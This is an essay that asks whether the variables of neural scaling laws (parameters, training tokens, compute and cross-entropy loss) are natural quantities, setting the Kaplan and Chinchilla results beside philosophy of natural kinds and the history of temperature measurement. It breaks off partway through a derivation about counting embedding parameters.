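# Compute, parameter count and cross-entropy loss: are the variables of neural scaling laws natural quantities?

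## Scaling laws and the quantities they relate

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it processed in training and the amount of computation the training took. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying one of these quantities by a fixed factor multiplies the error, or the part of it that training can remove, by another fixed factor. Companies use scaling laws to plan large training runs, which cost too much to repeat. Engineers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and read off how big the large model should be and how much text it needs.

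The curves are regular enough to invite comparison with physics. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares scaling laws to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which people also found by measurement before anyone could derive them. But Boyle's law relates pressure and volume, and it is less clear what a parameter count or a loss per token measures. Somebody chose what to count, and it is hard to judge whether they could reasonably have chosen differently until we know exactly what the quantities are.

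### Tokens and loss

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the study behind much of the later work. In training, the model makes a prediction at each position in the text, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

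The score for this task is the cross-entropy loss, L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all predicted tokens. A lower loss means better predictions.

Suppose the tokenizer splits the sentence "The dog barked." into "The", "dog", "barked" and the full stop. The model gives "dog" a probability of 1/8 after "The", "barked" 1/4 after "The dog", and the full stop 1/2 after "The dog barked". With logarithms to base 2, the three penalties are 3, 2 and 1 bits, and their average is a loss of 2 bits per token. With natural logarithms, which most papers on scaling use, the penalties are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69 nats, and the loss is 1.39 nats per token. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the choice of logarithm changes only the unit.

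A model would also score 1.39 nats if at every step it spread its probability evenly over four tokens, one of them correct. A model that spread it evenly over all 50,257 tokens would score 10.8 nats. No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because the preceding text often doesn't determine the next word.

### Parameters, training tokens and compute

A model is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is how many there are. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass that list through a stack of layers. The length of the list is the model's "width". The embedding layer comes before the stack and is a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The output layer, or "head", comes after the stack and turns the final list into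 a score for every token. Some models use the same table for both layers.

According to Kaplan and colleagues, the layers between the embedding table and the output hold about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)² parameters. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, that is 1.47 billion. The embedding table adds 50,257 × 1,600, or 80 million, which is about 5 per cent more. In very small models the table can hold more parameters than the rest of the model, so it matters a good deal whether the parameter count N includes it.

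D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. If no text is repeated, D is also the size of the dataset.

C, the training compute, is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of the calculation. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then has to work backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over the whole run

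C ≈ 6ND.

### Two formulas

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the embeddings, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They reported three power laws:

L = (N_c/N)^0.076

L = (D_c/D)^0.095

L = (C_c/C)^0.050

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants, and each law holds only when the other resources are not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The study's best argument for using N as a variable was that little else about the model's shape seemed to matter. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of the 48-layer model above.

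The C in the third law was already a corrected figure, an estimate of the least compute that could have reached the same loss if the model had processed far fewer tokens per parameter update. The raw compute count also followed a power law, but less cleanly.

None of the three laws has a floor: with enough of everything, the loss goes to zero. The authors knew this could not hold for ever. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula that had a floor built in:

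L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula, named after the model the team built to test it. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens.

The argument for this form starts by splitting a model's loss into three parts: the loss of an ideal predictor, the extra loss of the best possible model with N parameters, and the further loss of the model that training actually produced. This split is always possible, but the form also assumes that the two extra losses follow power laws and that the last one depends on D and not on N. Theory for much simpler networks and training methods suggested exponents around 1/2. The fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the constants come from the data, and the theory supplied little more than the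 general form.

The two studies gave very different estimates of how fast N should grow with compute, largely because they counted different things, but the practical test supported Hoffmann's estimate. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, used about the same compute as its predecessor Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

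*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, re-estimated the published constants. It recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a figure in the original paper, then fitted the formula again. The new values were A = 482, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.817. The published constants were off because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding added to the error. They implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla. The new estimates are still imprecise, with a standard error of 1,293 on B.

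### Splitting a compute budget

Suppose a laboratory can afford C operations and wants the lowest loss it can get. Because C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, which has to be C/(6N). The formula then depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A bigger model shrinks the second term, but it leaves compute for fewer tokens, so the third term grows. At the lowest point the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, as Pearce and Song (2024) do in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, and multiplying through by N gives

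αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, in other words, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. Putting C/(6N) in place of D and solving for N gives

N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

So the best model size grows as C to the power β/(α+β), and the best number of tokens grows as C to the power α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, and parameters and tokens should grow in the same proportion.

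The excess loss, L − E, is the sum of the size term and the data term. The size term falls as N^−α, and N_opt grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so at the optimum the size term falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term falls at the same rate, so the excess loss does too.

With the Epoch AI constants, β/(α+β) is 0.513 and αβ/(α+β) is 0.178. Ten times the compute, split optimally between N and D, therefore removes about a third of the excess loss and leaves E unchanged. The power law in compute follows from the power laws in N and D, but it holds only when compute is split this way at every scale.

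### The 70-billion-parameter example

Chinchilla itself makes a convenient example. With N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion,

C = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is also the figure that Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) give for Chinchilla in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. For the loss, N^0.3478 comes to about 5,915, so the size term is 482/5,915 = 0.081. D^0.3658 comes to about 27,740, so the data term is 2085.43/27,740 = 0.075. The prediction is

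L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97 nats per token,

or 2.85 bits. A model with that loss gives the right token a probability of about one in seven (a geometric average). The two penalties are nearly equal, and since α and β are nearly equal too, the model should sit close to the optimum. It does: for this budget the formula for N_opt gives 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens.

The same compute could have bought very different models.

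| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.03 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 0.037 | 0.175 | 2.03 |

A tenfold mistake in either direction raises the loss by about 0.06 nats. With these constants, a well-proportioned run could reach the resulting loss of 2.03 with less than a fifth of the operations. Because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in resources, a small error in a fitted curve can matter a great deal.

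There are errors of about that size. The original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give 1.92 for the middle row instead of 1.97. Their largest models had some 16 billion parameters, so any figure for 70 billion is an extrapolation. The outer rows are even less certain. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to two large grids of training runs. They found it accurate in the middle but wrong by up to several per cent in the corners, where N and D are badly out of proportion. An error of several per cent in 2.03 would be as large as the whole difference between the rows.

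They attribute the fault to adding the two penalties, which implies that the benefit of extra data does not depend on model size. In both grids it does. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power k, where k = 1 gives the Chinchilla formula. On their own grid this cut the error for the most distant extrapolation from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent, though only three runs tested it. On the other grid, which had seven such runs, it made hardly any difference (2.5 against 2.3). The expression for the optimum keeps the same algebraic form, but its constants change, and at the scale of the largest current models the two formulas' optimal ratios of tokens to parameters differ a hundredfold.

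Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, would drop the Chinchilla formula altogether, because it has little theory behind it and an ordinary regression with a small neural network fits the losses better. For now, the formula remains the common baseline. The three authors list half a dozen recent studies that use it, and remark that nobody took up the corresponding formula from Kaplan and colleagues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, but warns that it minimises only the loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may well prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

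### What had to be chosen

Simon and colleagues write that the final loss depends on three variables, which are compute, data and the size of the network. In the usual setting only two of these are independent, because researchers calculate compute (C) from network size (N) and data (D). Hoffmann and colleagues call compute a "deterministic function" of N and D. For six models of different sizes, they replaced the simple product 6ND with a fuller count of the operations and got results between 0.99 and 1.10 times that product. N and D are therefore enough to calculate C approximately. Different combinations of N and D can give the same C, however, and the table shows that one value of C goes with many losses.

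Even L(N, D) is only loosely a function. As Porian and colleagues point out in a footnote, there are many models with N parameters and many ways to train each on D tokens. Ideally, L(N, D) refers to the lowest loss that any of these can achieve, but researchers plot the lowest loss anyone has found so far.

The founding papers contain other decisions of this kind. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table from N because the curves were cleaner without it, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. Both groups measured data in tokens and loss per token, and a different tokenizer would have split the same text into a different number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they wrote that N_c, D_c and C_c depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. They emphasized the exponents instead, but the exponents also describe how one count changes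 with another.

Suppose a second, equally competent team had studied the same models without reading any of these papers. It might have reported its losses in bits, but that difference wouldn't matter. Which of N, D, C and L would it have had to choose the same way?

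## What would make a quantity natural, with temperature as the example

Philosophers ask a similar question about classifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a kind as natural if it follows divisions that exist in the world and doesn't depend on what people want or do. Gold easily meets this definition, unlike "things small enough to take on a plane as hand luggage". Most of this literature is about kinds, which sort things into groups, but the same problem arises for quantities, which also put things in order.

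Language models fit the definition awkwardly because people build them for their own purposes. But once a model is trained, nobody chooses how well it predicts text. Only some of its features affect how well it predicts, and a variable may or may not track those features.

### Green, grue and the choice of variable

Nelson Goodman explained in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) why observations alone can't settle which classification to use. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before that date. If the date is the end of 2050 and every emerald examined so far was green, then all of those emeralds were also grue, so the same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if someone first examines an emerald in 2051, the first statement implies that it will be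 green and the second that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it a trick word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its companion "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention the date to explain what "green" means. Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if, like "green", we can safely carry it over from old cases to new ones. He explained projectibility only by past use, since people have used "green" in predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever.

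The same thing can happen with numbers. The largest model in the study by Kaplan and colleagues had 1.5 billion parameters. We can define N* as equal to the parameter count N up to that size and equal to N²/(1.5 billion) above it. Every model in the study fits a power law in N* exactly as well as one in N. But for a model with 150 billion parameters, N* is a hundred times as large as N, and the law in N* predicts a loss about 30 per cent lower than the law in N does. The study's data can't rule out N*, although nobody would use it.

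According to Quine (1969), a projectible predicate is true of all the things of some kind and of nothing else. We expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones, if one of the grue ones is blue. Quine admitted that similarity is a dubious notion that nobody had managed to define in more basic terms. People are born with a rough sense of it, which science then corrects. A marsupial mouse looks like an ordinary mouse, but in evolutionary theory it belongs with the kangaroo. A variable can likewise be familiar and still be the wrong one, and this may be true of parameter count, which researchers have used for only a few years.

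In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) took the difference between green and grue to be a fact about the world. He used "property" broadly, so that any class of things, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, and sharing one means very little. In his view, a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties bear on what things can cause. Lewis also allowed for degrees of naturalness. There may be no single basic property of being metallic, but if every metallic thing had one or another of a close-knit family of basic properties, being metallic would still be natural, though imperfectly so. A parameter count might be natural in the same way.

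Lewis needed natural properties partly for his account of laws. He held that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever summary of all the facts best combines simplicity with information. But any theory, however complicated, can be made to look simple by choosing the right vocabulary. If we invent a predicate F that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true, the whole theory shrinks to "everything is F". Lewis blocked this by requiring the summary to use words for natural properties.

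A scaling law is easy to rig in this way. If we define Z as the number that makes L = 1/Z true for each model, the law has no fitted constants and never fails, but Z is just the reciprocal of the loss. A simple law is therefore evidence that a variable is natural only to the extent that we can determine the variable without using the loss. This matters for "effective" quantities, which researchers obtain by fitting a correction to a raw count.

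Parameter counts and losses could be natural quantities even though they aren't part of basic physics. Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that sciences such as psychology and economics can have real kinds and laws of their own. One of his examples was Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay with banknotes, strings of shell beads or cheques. To state the law in physical terms, a physicist would have to list all these events and join them with "or". Because the events have nothing interesting in common physically, Fodor concluded that the list doesn't describe a kind in physics, even though money is a kind in economics. A parameter is a bit like money in this respect, since engineers can store the same number in very different hardware.

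This view is still controversial. Loewer's *Why is there Anything Except Physics* explains that Fodor and his critic Jaegwon Kim agreed that everything in the other sciences consists of physical things and that the laws of physics are complete within its own domain. They disagreed about whether the other sciences have kinds and laws that don't reduce to physics. One of Kim's arguments concerned jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Experiments on jadeite tell you little about nephrite, so "jade" isn't projectible, and Kim thought that any kind with many different physical forms should have the same problem. We can test whether parameter count, N, has this problem by checking whether one law holds for it across several quite different network designs.

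### Scales and harmless changes

Measurement theory separates the facts in a measurement from the conventions more exactly. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. Most of the examples below come from his list, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reprints.

| Scale | Permissible changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Numbers on players' shirts |
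| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, counts, temperature in kelvin |

A 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre rope, and the ratio is the same in feet. But calling a day at 20°C twice as hot as a day at 10°C makes no sense, because in Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50.

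Krantz, Luce and colleagues (1971) gave this idea a mathematical basis in *Foundations of Measurement*. They start from comparisons that need no numbers, such as which of two rods is longer, or whether two rods laid end to end are longer than a third. If the comparisons obey certain rules, one can prove that numbers can be assigned to the rods so that longer rods get larger numbers and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. One can also prove how much choice remains in assigning the numbers, which for length is only the choice of unit. Temperature is harder because it doesn't add in this way. If you pour a cup of water at 50 degrees into another cup at 50 degrees, you get more water at the same temperature.

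Parameters and tokens do add, and one can count them without error. By this standard they are much better off than temperature was for most of its history. But N can be a perfect count of a model's adjustable numbers and still be a poor measure of how much the model can learn. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that a set of numbers doesn't have a scale type apart from the question someone uses it to answer. They describe a reception where the hosts gave arriving guests raffle tickets numbered from 1. When ticket 126 won, one guest checked whether it was hers, then looked round and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. She had used the same number first as a label and then as a count of the guests.

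We can also ask which changes a power law survives. Take the law L = (N_c/N)^0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues. If a second team counts parameters in thousands, N_c shrinks by the same factor as N and the exponent stays where it was. If the team uses M = N² instead, it gets

L = (N_c²/M)^0.038,

which is still a power law, though the exponent has halved. Finally, suppose the team adds something to N that doesn't grow in proportion to N, as the embedding table doesn't. The law in the new count is then no longer an exact power law, and a fitted exponent will depend on the range of model sizes in the study.

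We therefore can't use a power law to choose between N and N², and the exponent has a definite value only once everyone agrees to use N.

### Thermometers that disagreed

Temperature once had all of these problems, and physicists eventually solved most of them. The standard history is Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that he couldn't find out what the degrees on existing thermometers meant. Each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, according to NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*. The remedy was to use fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice and the boiling of water.

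To use a fixed point, though, people had to know that it was fixed, and they had no trustworthy thermometer to check it with. The boiling point of water changes with air pressure, and water in a clean glass vessel can get noticeably hotter than 100°C before it boils. The steam's temperature is steadier, and in 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended that instrument makers put the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

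Even perfect fixed points settle only two readings. To get the rest, a maker marked the level of the mercury in melting ice as 0 and its level at the boiling point as 100, then divided the distance between them into a hundred equal parts. That works if mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Makers could treat alcohol or water in the same way, and the NYU notes reproduce a table from Chang of what happens if they do:

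| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at the fixed points because their makers calibrated them to, and they disagree everywhere else. When the mercury is halfway up its scale, the water is only about a quarter of the way up its own.

Deciding which of them is right raises what philosophers call the coordination problem and Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. We want to know the temperature, X, which we can't observe directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. For that we need a law of the form X = f(Y). To test the law we would have to know both X and Y, but we can learn X only through a law of this kind.

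People tried to solve the problem with theory. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc mixed weighed amounts of hot and cold water and calculated the temperature the mixture should have. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees, for instance, should give 50. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values, so De Luc declared mercury the best liquid. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted. Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for air instead, using a theory in which heat is a fluid called caloric. His argument depended on that theory, which physicists later abandoned.

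In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to judge types of thermometer without a theory of heat or knowledge of the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied some detail of their construction. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other even when Regnault changed the density of the air. His test assumes that a real quantity can't have two different values in the same situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value.

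Regnault's test could show that a type of thermometer was bad, but not that one was right, since two broken thermometers stuck at 20 would agree perfectly. Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is better evidence. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when it is warmer or colder than the rest of the circuit. According to the NYU notes, he got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. Over this range, the current in the thermocouple, the expansion of alcohol and the expansion of air all changed in proportion to one another. Such different effects would probably not do this unless they all depended on the same thing. However, the readings were closer to one another than to the modern value, which is −38.8°C.

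### A scale that needs no particular substance

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, finally defined temperature without reference to mercury, air or any other material. He built on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. A heat engine takes in an amount of heat Q₁ from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest, Q₂, to something cold. For an ideal engine, one that could run equally well in reverse, the ratio of Q₁ to Q₂ depends only on the two temperatures. It makes no difference whether the engine contains steam, air or something else. In the 1850s Thomson therefore used this ratio to define temperature:

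T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

For an ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice, the ratio T₁/T₂ is about 1.366. That left only the size of the degree to choose. If we keep a hundred degrees between the two points, then T₁ − T₂ = 100, so T₂ = 100/0.366, or about 273, and T₁ is about 373. In Stevens's terms, temperature had moved from an interval scale to a ratio scale, so it now made sense to call one thing twice as hot as another.

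Thomson had proposed a different scale in 1848, on which a unit of heat does the same amount of work each time it falls by one degree, wherever on the scale the degree lies. In modern terms, readings on the 1848 scale are proportional to the logarithm of readings on the later one, apart from the choice of zero, so absolute zero would be minus infinity. Like the later scale, the 1848 scale doesn't depend on any substance, and both put everything in the same order of hotness. Thomson preferred the later scale because it agreed closely with the air thermometer and gave simpler formulas. So even in the best case we have, nature determined what the numbers had to track, but the choice between scales that did so was a matter of convenience.

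Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson still had to connect his definition with real thermometers. He and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured how much the gases cooled. They used the results to estimate how far a real gas departs from an ideal one, whose expansion follows the absolute scale exactly. For air, the corrections were small. Machin's *Evolution of temperature measurement* dates the convergence of practical and thermodynamic thermometry to the late 1880s and early 1900s. Since 2019, the kelvin has been defined by a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, instead of by the properties of water.

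### Four tests

This history suggests four questions to ask about N, D, C and L.

*Does the law still hold under an equally good way of measuring the quantity?* A gas at constant pressure expands by nearly equal amounts for equal steps on the mercury scale. On the water scale in the table, it would expand about as much over the first 5 degrees as over the last 43. Anyone who started with a water thermometer would have missed this simple law or found a more complicated version of it.

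This test needs a limit, because N* shows that some way of recounting will spoil any law. An alternative count should matter only if a competent researcher might have chosen it for reasons unrelated to the fit. A new unit changes only the constants, which is harmless. A count that changes the exponent is more serious, and one that changes the advice on how to allocate a compute budget is more serious still.

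*Do independent methods of measurement agree?* Two people who count parameters by the same rule will get the same number, but their counts are no more independent than the readings of two mercury thermometers made with the same glass. The coordination problem also remains, because we know N exactly but don't know that it measures the size that matters for learning. An estimate of that size made in a quite different way would be better evidence if it varied with N. For quantities that researchers can only infer from fitted curves, the test applies just as it did to thermometers.

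*Does the variable screen off other details?* A variable screens off other details if knowing them doesn't help us predict the outcome once we know the variable's value. When two bodies touch, their temperatures determine which way heat flows, regardless of what they are made of, how big they are or how they got hot. But temperature doesn't screen off these details for every outcome. The amount of heat needed to warm a body by one degree depends heavily on its size and material. We therefore have to ask which outcome the variable is supposed to determine.

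Kaplan and colleagues ran a test of this kind, with loss as the outcome, when they compared networks of 6 and 48 layers. The losses differed by up to 3 per cent. By the study's power law, cutting a model's parameters by about a third would raise its loss that much, but the 6-layer network had only about a tenth fewer parameters than the 48-layer one. If the gap was close to 3 per cent, parameter count explains only part of it, and N screens off shape only roughly.

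*Does a theory give the variable a role beyond the fit?* Khalidi writes that scientists look for categories that explain things and enter into new generalizations. Temperature does this well. It determines the efficiency of an ideal engine, and it also appears in the laws for the light from a furnace, the speed of chemical reactions and the electrical noise in a wire. Z, the loss under another name, has no such role. For scaling laws, the closest equivalent so far is a group of simplified models in which N and D appear for a theoretical reason.

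A variable may do well on some of these tests and badly on others, as we should expect if naturalness comes in degrees. Failing a test doesn't prove that there is nothing to measure. Temperature existed in 1800, but it would have done poorly on two of the tests, because different thermometers disagreed and nobody had a good theory of heat.

### Is usefulness enough?

A conventionalist would reply that these requirements are too strict. Engineers need quantities they can count, budget for and put into a formula. N, D and C meet these needs, and Hoffmann and colleagues used them to plan a model that beat one four times its size. Anyone who finds another count more useful can use that instead. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, finds a similar attitude in Goodman, who would grant only that some kinds are relevant for particular purposes. Polymer science, cognitive psychology and forestry each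 have kinds that suit their own interests, and there may be no further question about which of them are natural.

The conventionalist can also answer Lewis's argument about rigged vocabulary. Eddon and Meacham (2015), in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, compare several versions of Lewis's account of laws that do without perfectly natural properties. One could, for example, ask for the best summary in the vocabulary a science already has. That would exclude F and Z without any claim about the structure of the world. It would also protect whatever vocabulary the science started with, which is a drawback when that vocabulary is in doubt.

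The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because scaling laws are mainly used to predict the results of training runs larger than any in the data, and a variable has to be projectible to be useful for that. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, goes further and argues that a kind's naturalness is its degree of projectibility. On that view even a conventionalist should care about the tests, since a law that depends on an arbitrary choice of count, or on details the variable leaves out, is more likely to fail outside the range where people have checked it. Mercury thermometers worked well for fevers and weather, but that didn't show how they would behave at high temperatures.

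The conventionalist is right that different purposes can call for different counts. Someone who pays for computer time should count every operation the machines perform, while someone who wants to predict the loss may do better to leave out operations that contribute nothing to it. Both can be right, provided that neither uses exponents fitted to the other's count.

But when two teams with the same purpose get different predictions from their counts, at least one prediction will be wrong. Cleaner curves over a range of small models don't guarantee better predictions for large ones, though a conventionalist would accept them as reason enough to leave the embedding table out of N.

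## Counting parameters: why two studies found different laws

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of their parameter count, while Hoffmann and colleagues later included it. The two teams also reached different laws for compute-optimal training. The best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 in the earlier study and as C^0.50 in the later one.

With an exponent of 0.73, the optimal model for ten times the compute has 5.4 times as many parameters and is trained on 1.9 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.50, both grow 3.2 times. This difference compounds as compute grows. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a model of about 820 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for about 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

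The exponent of 0.73 comes from the team's corrected compute figure, which adjusts for batch size, the number of tokens per parameter update. Porian and colleagues point out that the exponent was 0.88 with the raw compute count. That exponent would have put the best model at nearly 4 trillion parameters. They add that the law influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and of several later models.

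The exponent of 0.50 didn't depend much on how Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their data. They got 0.50 from the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute. They got 0.49 by fixing nine compute budgets, training models of many sizes at each and finding the size with the lowest loss. Fitting the Chinchilla formula gave 0.46. When they repeated the fixed-budget method on a different web corpus and on computer code, the exponents were 0.50 and 0.53.

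The later study attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Engineers usually raise it from near zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. The earlier study had used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate had barely begun to fall. This made short runs look worse than they needed to. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a similar explanation, attributing the disagreement to conclusions drawn from early, unfinished training. But in 2024 two groups independently traced much of the gap to how the earlier study had counted parameters.

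### The case for leaving out the embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter count because this gave cleaner curves across models of different depths. When they plotted loss against total parameters, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves. Without the embeddings, nearly all the curves merged into one, except for models with fewer than two layers or very extreme shapes.

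The embeddings could separate the curves because their share of the total parameters depends on a network's shape. With a vocabulary of 50,257, a network with 2 layers and a width of 480 has about 29.5 million parameters in total, and so does one with 12 layers and a width of 310. But the shallow network has only 5.5 million of them in its layers, while the deep one has 13.8 million. If loss depends mainly on the parameters in the layers, the deep network's loss should be lower, by about 7 per cent according to the study's power law.

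So the team chose its variable because it gave the kind of law they were looking for. This is less suspicious than defining a quantity as the reciprocal of the loss, since anyone can count the parameters in the layers without training the model. The merging of the curves was also real evidence for the choice, because it meant that depth affected the loss less at a fixed non-embedding count than at a fixed total count.

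However, the team had made this comparison with models trained nearly to convergence on plenty of data, where compute was not a constraint. It then used the same parameter count, N, to decide how to divide a limited compute budget. In that setting N matters twice, as the size of the model and as a factor in the compute, C = 6ND.

The embedding layer takes almost no compute, because the model only looks up one row of the table for each token. The head takes more, because it scores every possible next token by multiplying the final list of numbers by a row for each entry in the vocabulary. In the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, the embedding layer and the head seem to have shared one table, which may be why leaving the table out of N also removed the head's operations from C.

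Counting the embedding table makes a larger proportional difference for small models. With a width of 512, 8 layers and the same vocabulary, a model has 25.2 million parameters in its layers and 25.7 million in the table, so the table is about half of the total. With a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, it has 6.4 billion in the layers and 206 million in the table, which is about 3 per cent of the total. The smallest model in the study had 768 parameters outside the embeddings. A one-layer network of width 8 would also have 768, plus 402,056 in its table.

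Because the table's share shrinks as models grow, leaving it out changes the exponent. The smallest and largest models that Porian and colleagues trained have 5.17 million and 902 million parameters with the head included, and 0.33 million and 826 million without it. If each trains on 20 tokens per parameter, counting the head, then N grows 174-fold from the small run to the large one and compute grows by the square of that, so the exponent is exactly 0.50. If the head is left out of the count, N grows about 2,500-fold and compute about 435,000-fold between the same two runs, and the exponent becomes 0.60.

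How parameters are counted also affects which run looks best. At a given value of 6ND without the head, a very small model has used far more compute than that value, so it looks more efficient than it is. This moves the apparent optimum at low budgets towards smaller models and makes the line from there to the large models even steeper.

### A calculation from the Chinchilla formula

Pearce and Song worked out how large this bias should be, mostly from figures that the two original studies had already published. They assumed that engineers keep the ratio of width to number of layers fixed as models grow. Call this ratio r. The number of non-embedding parameters is then

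N = 12 × layers × width² = (12/r) × width³,

so width grows as the cube root of N. The size of the embedding table is proportional to the width, so it grows as the cube root of N too:

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

The constant ω is the vocabulary size multiplied by (r/12)^(1/3). When this form was fitted to the Chinchilla models as a check, with the exponent left free, the exponent came out at 0.34, close to one third, and ω at 47,491, which implies a ratio r of about 39.

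Next they put N_total into the Chinchilla formula, while continuing to write compute as 6ND with the smaller count:

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B × (6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives the condition for the best model size:

αA × (N + (ω/3)N^(1/3)) / (N + ωN^(1/3))^(1+α) = βB × (6N/C)^β

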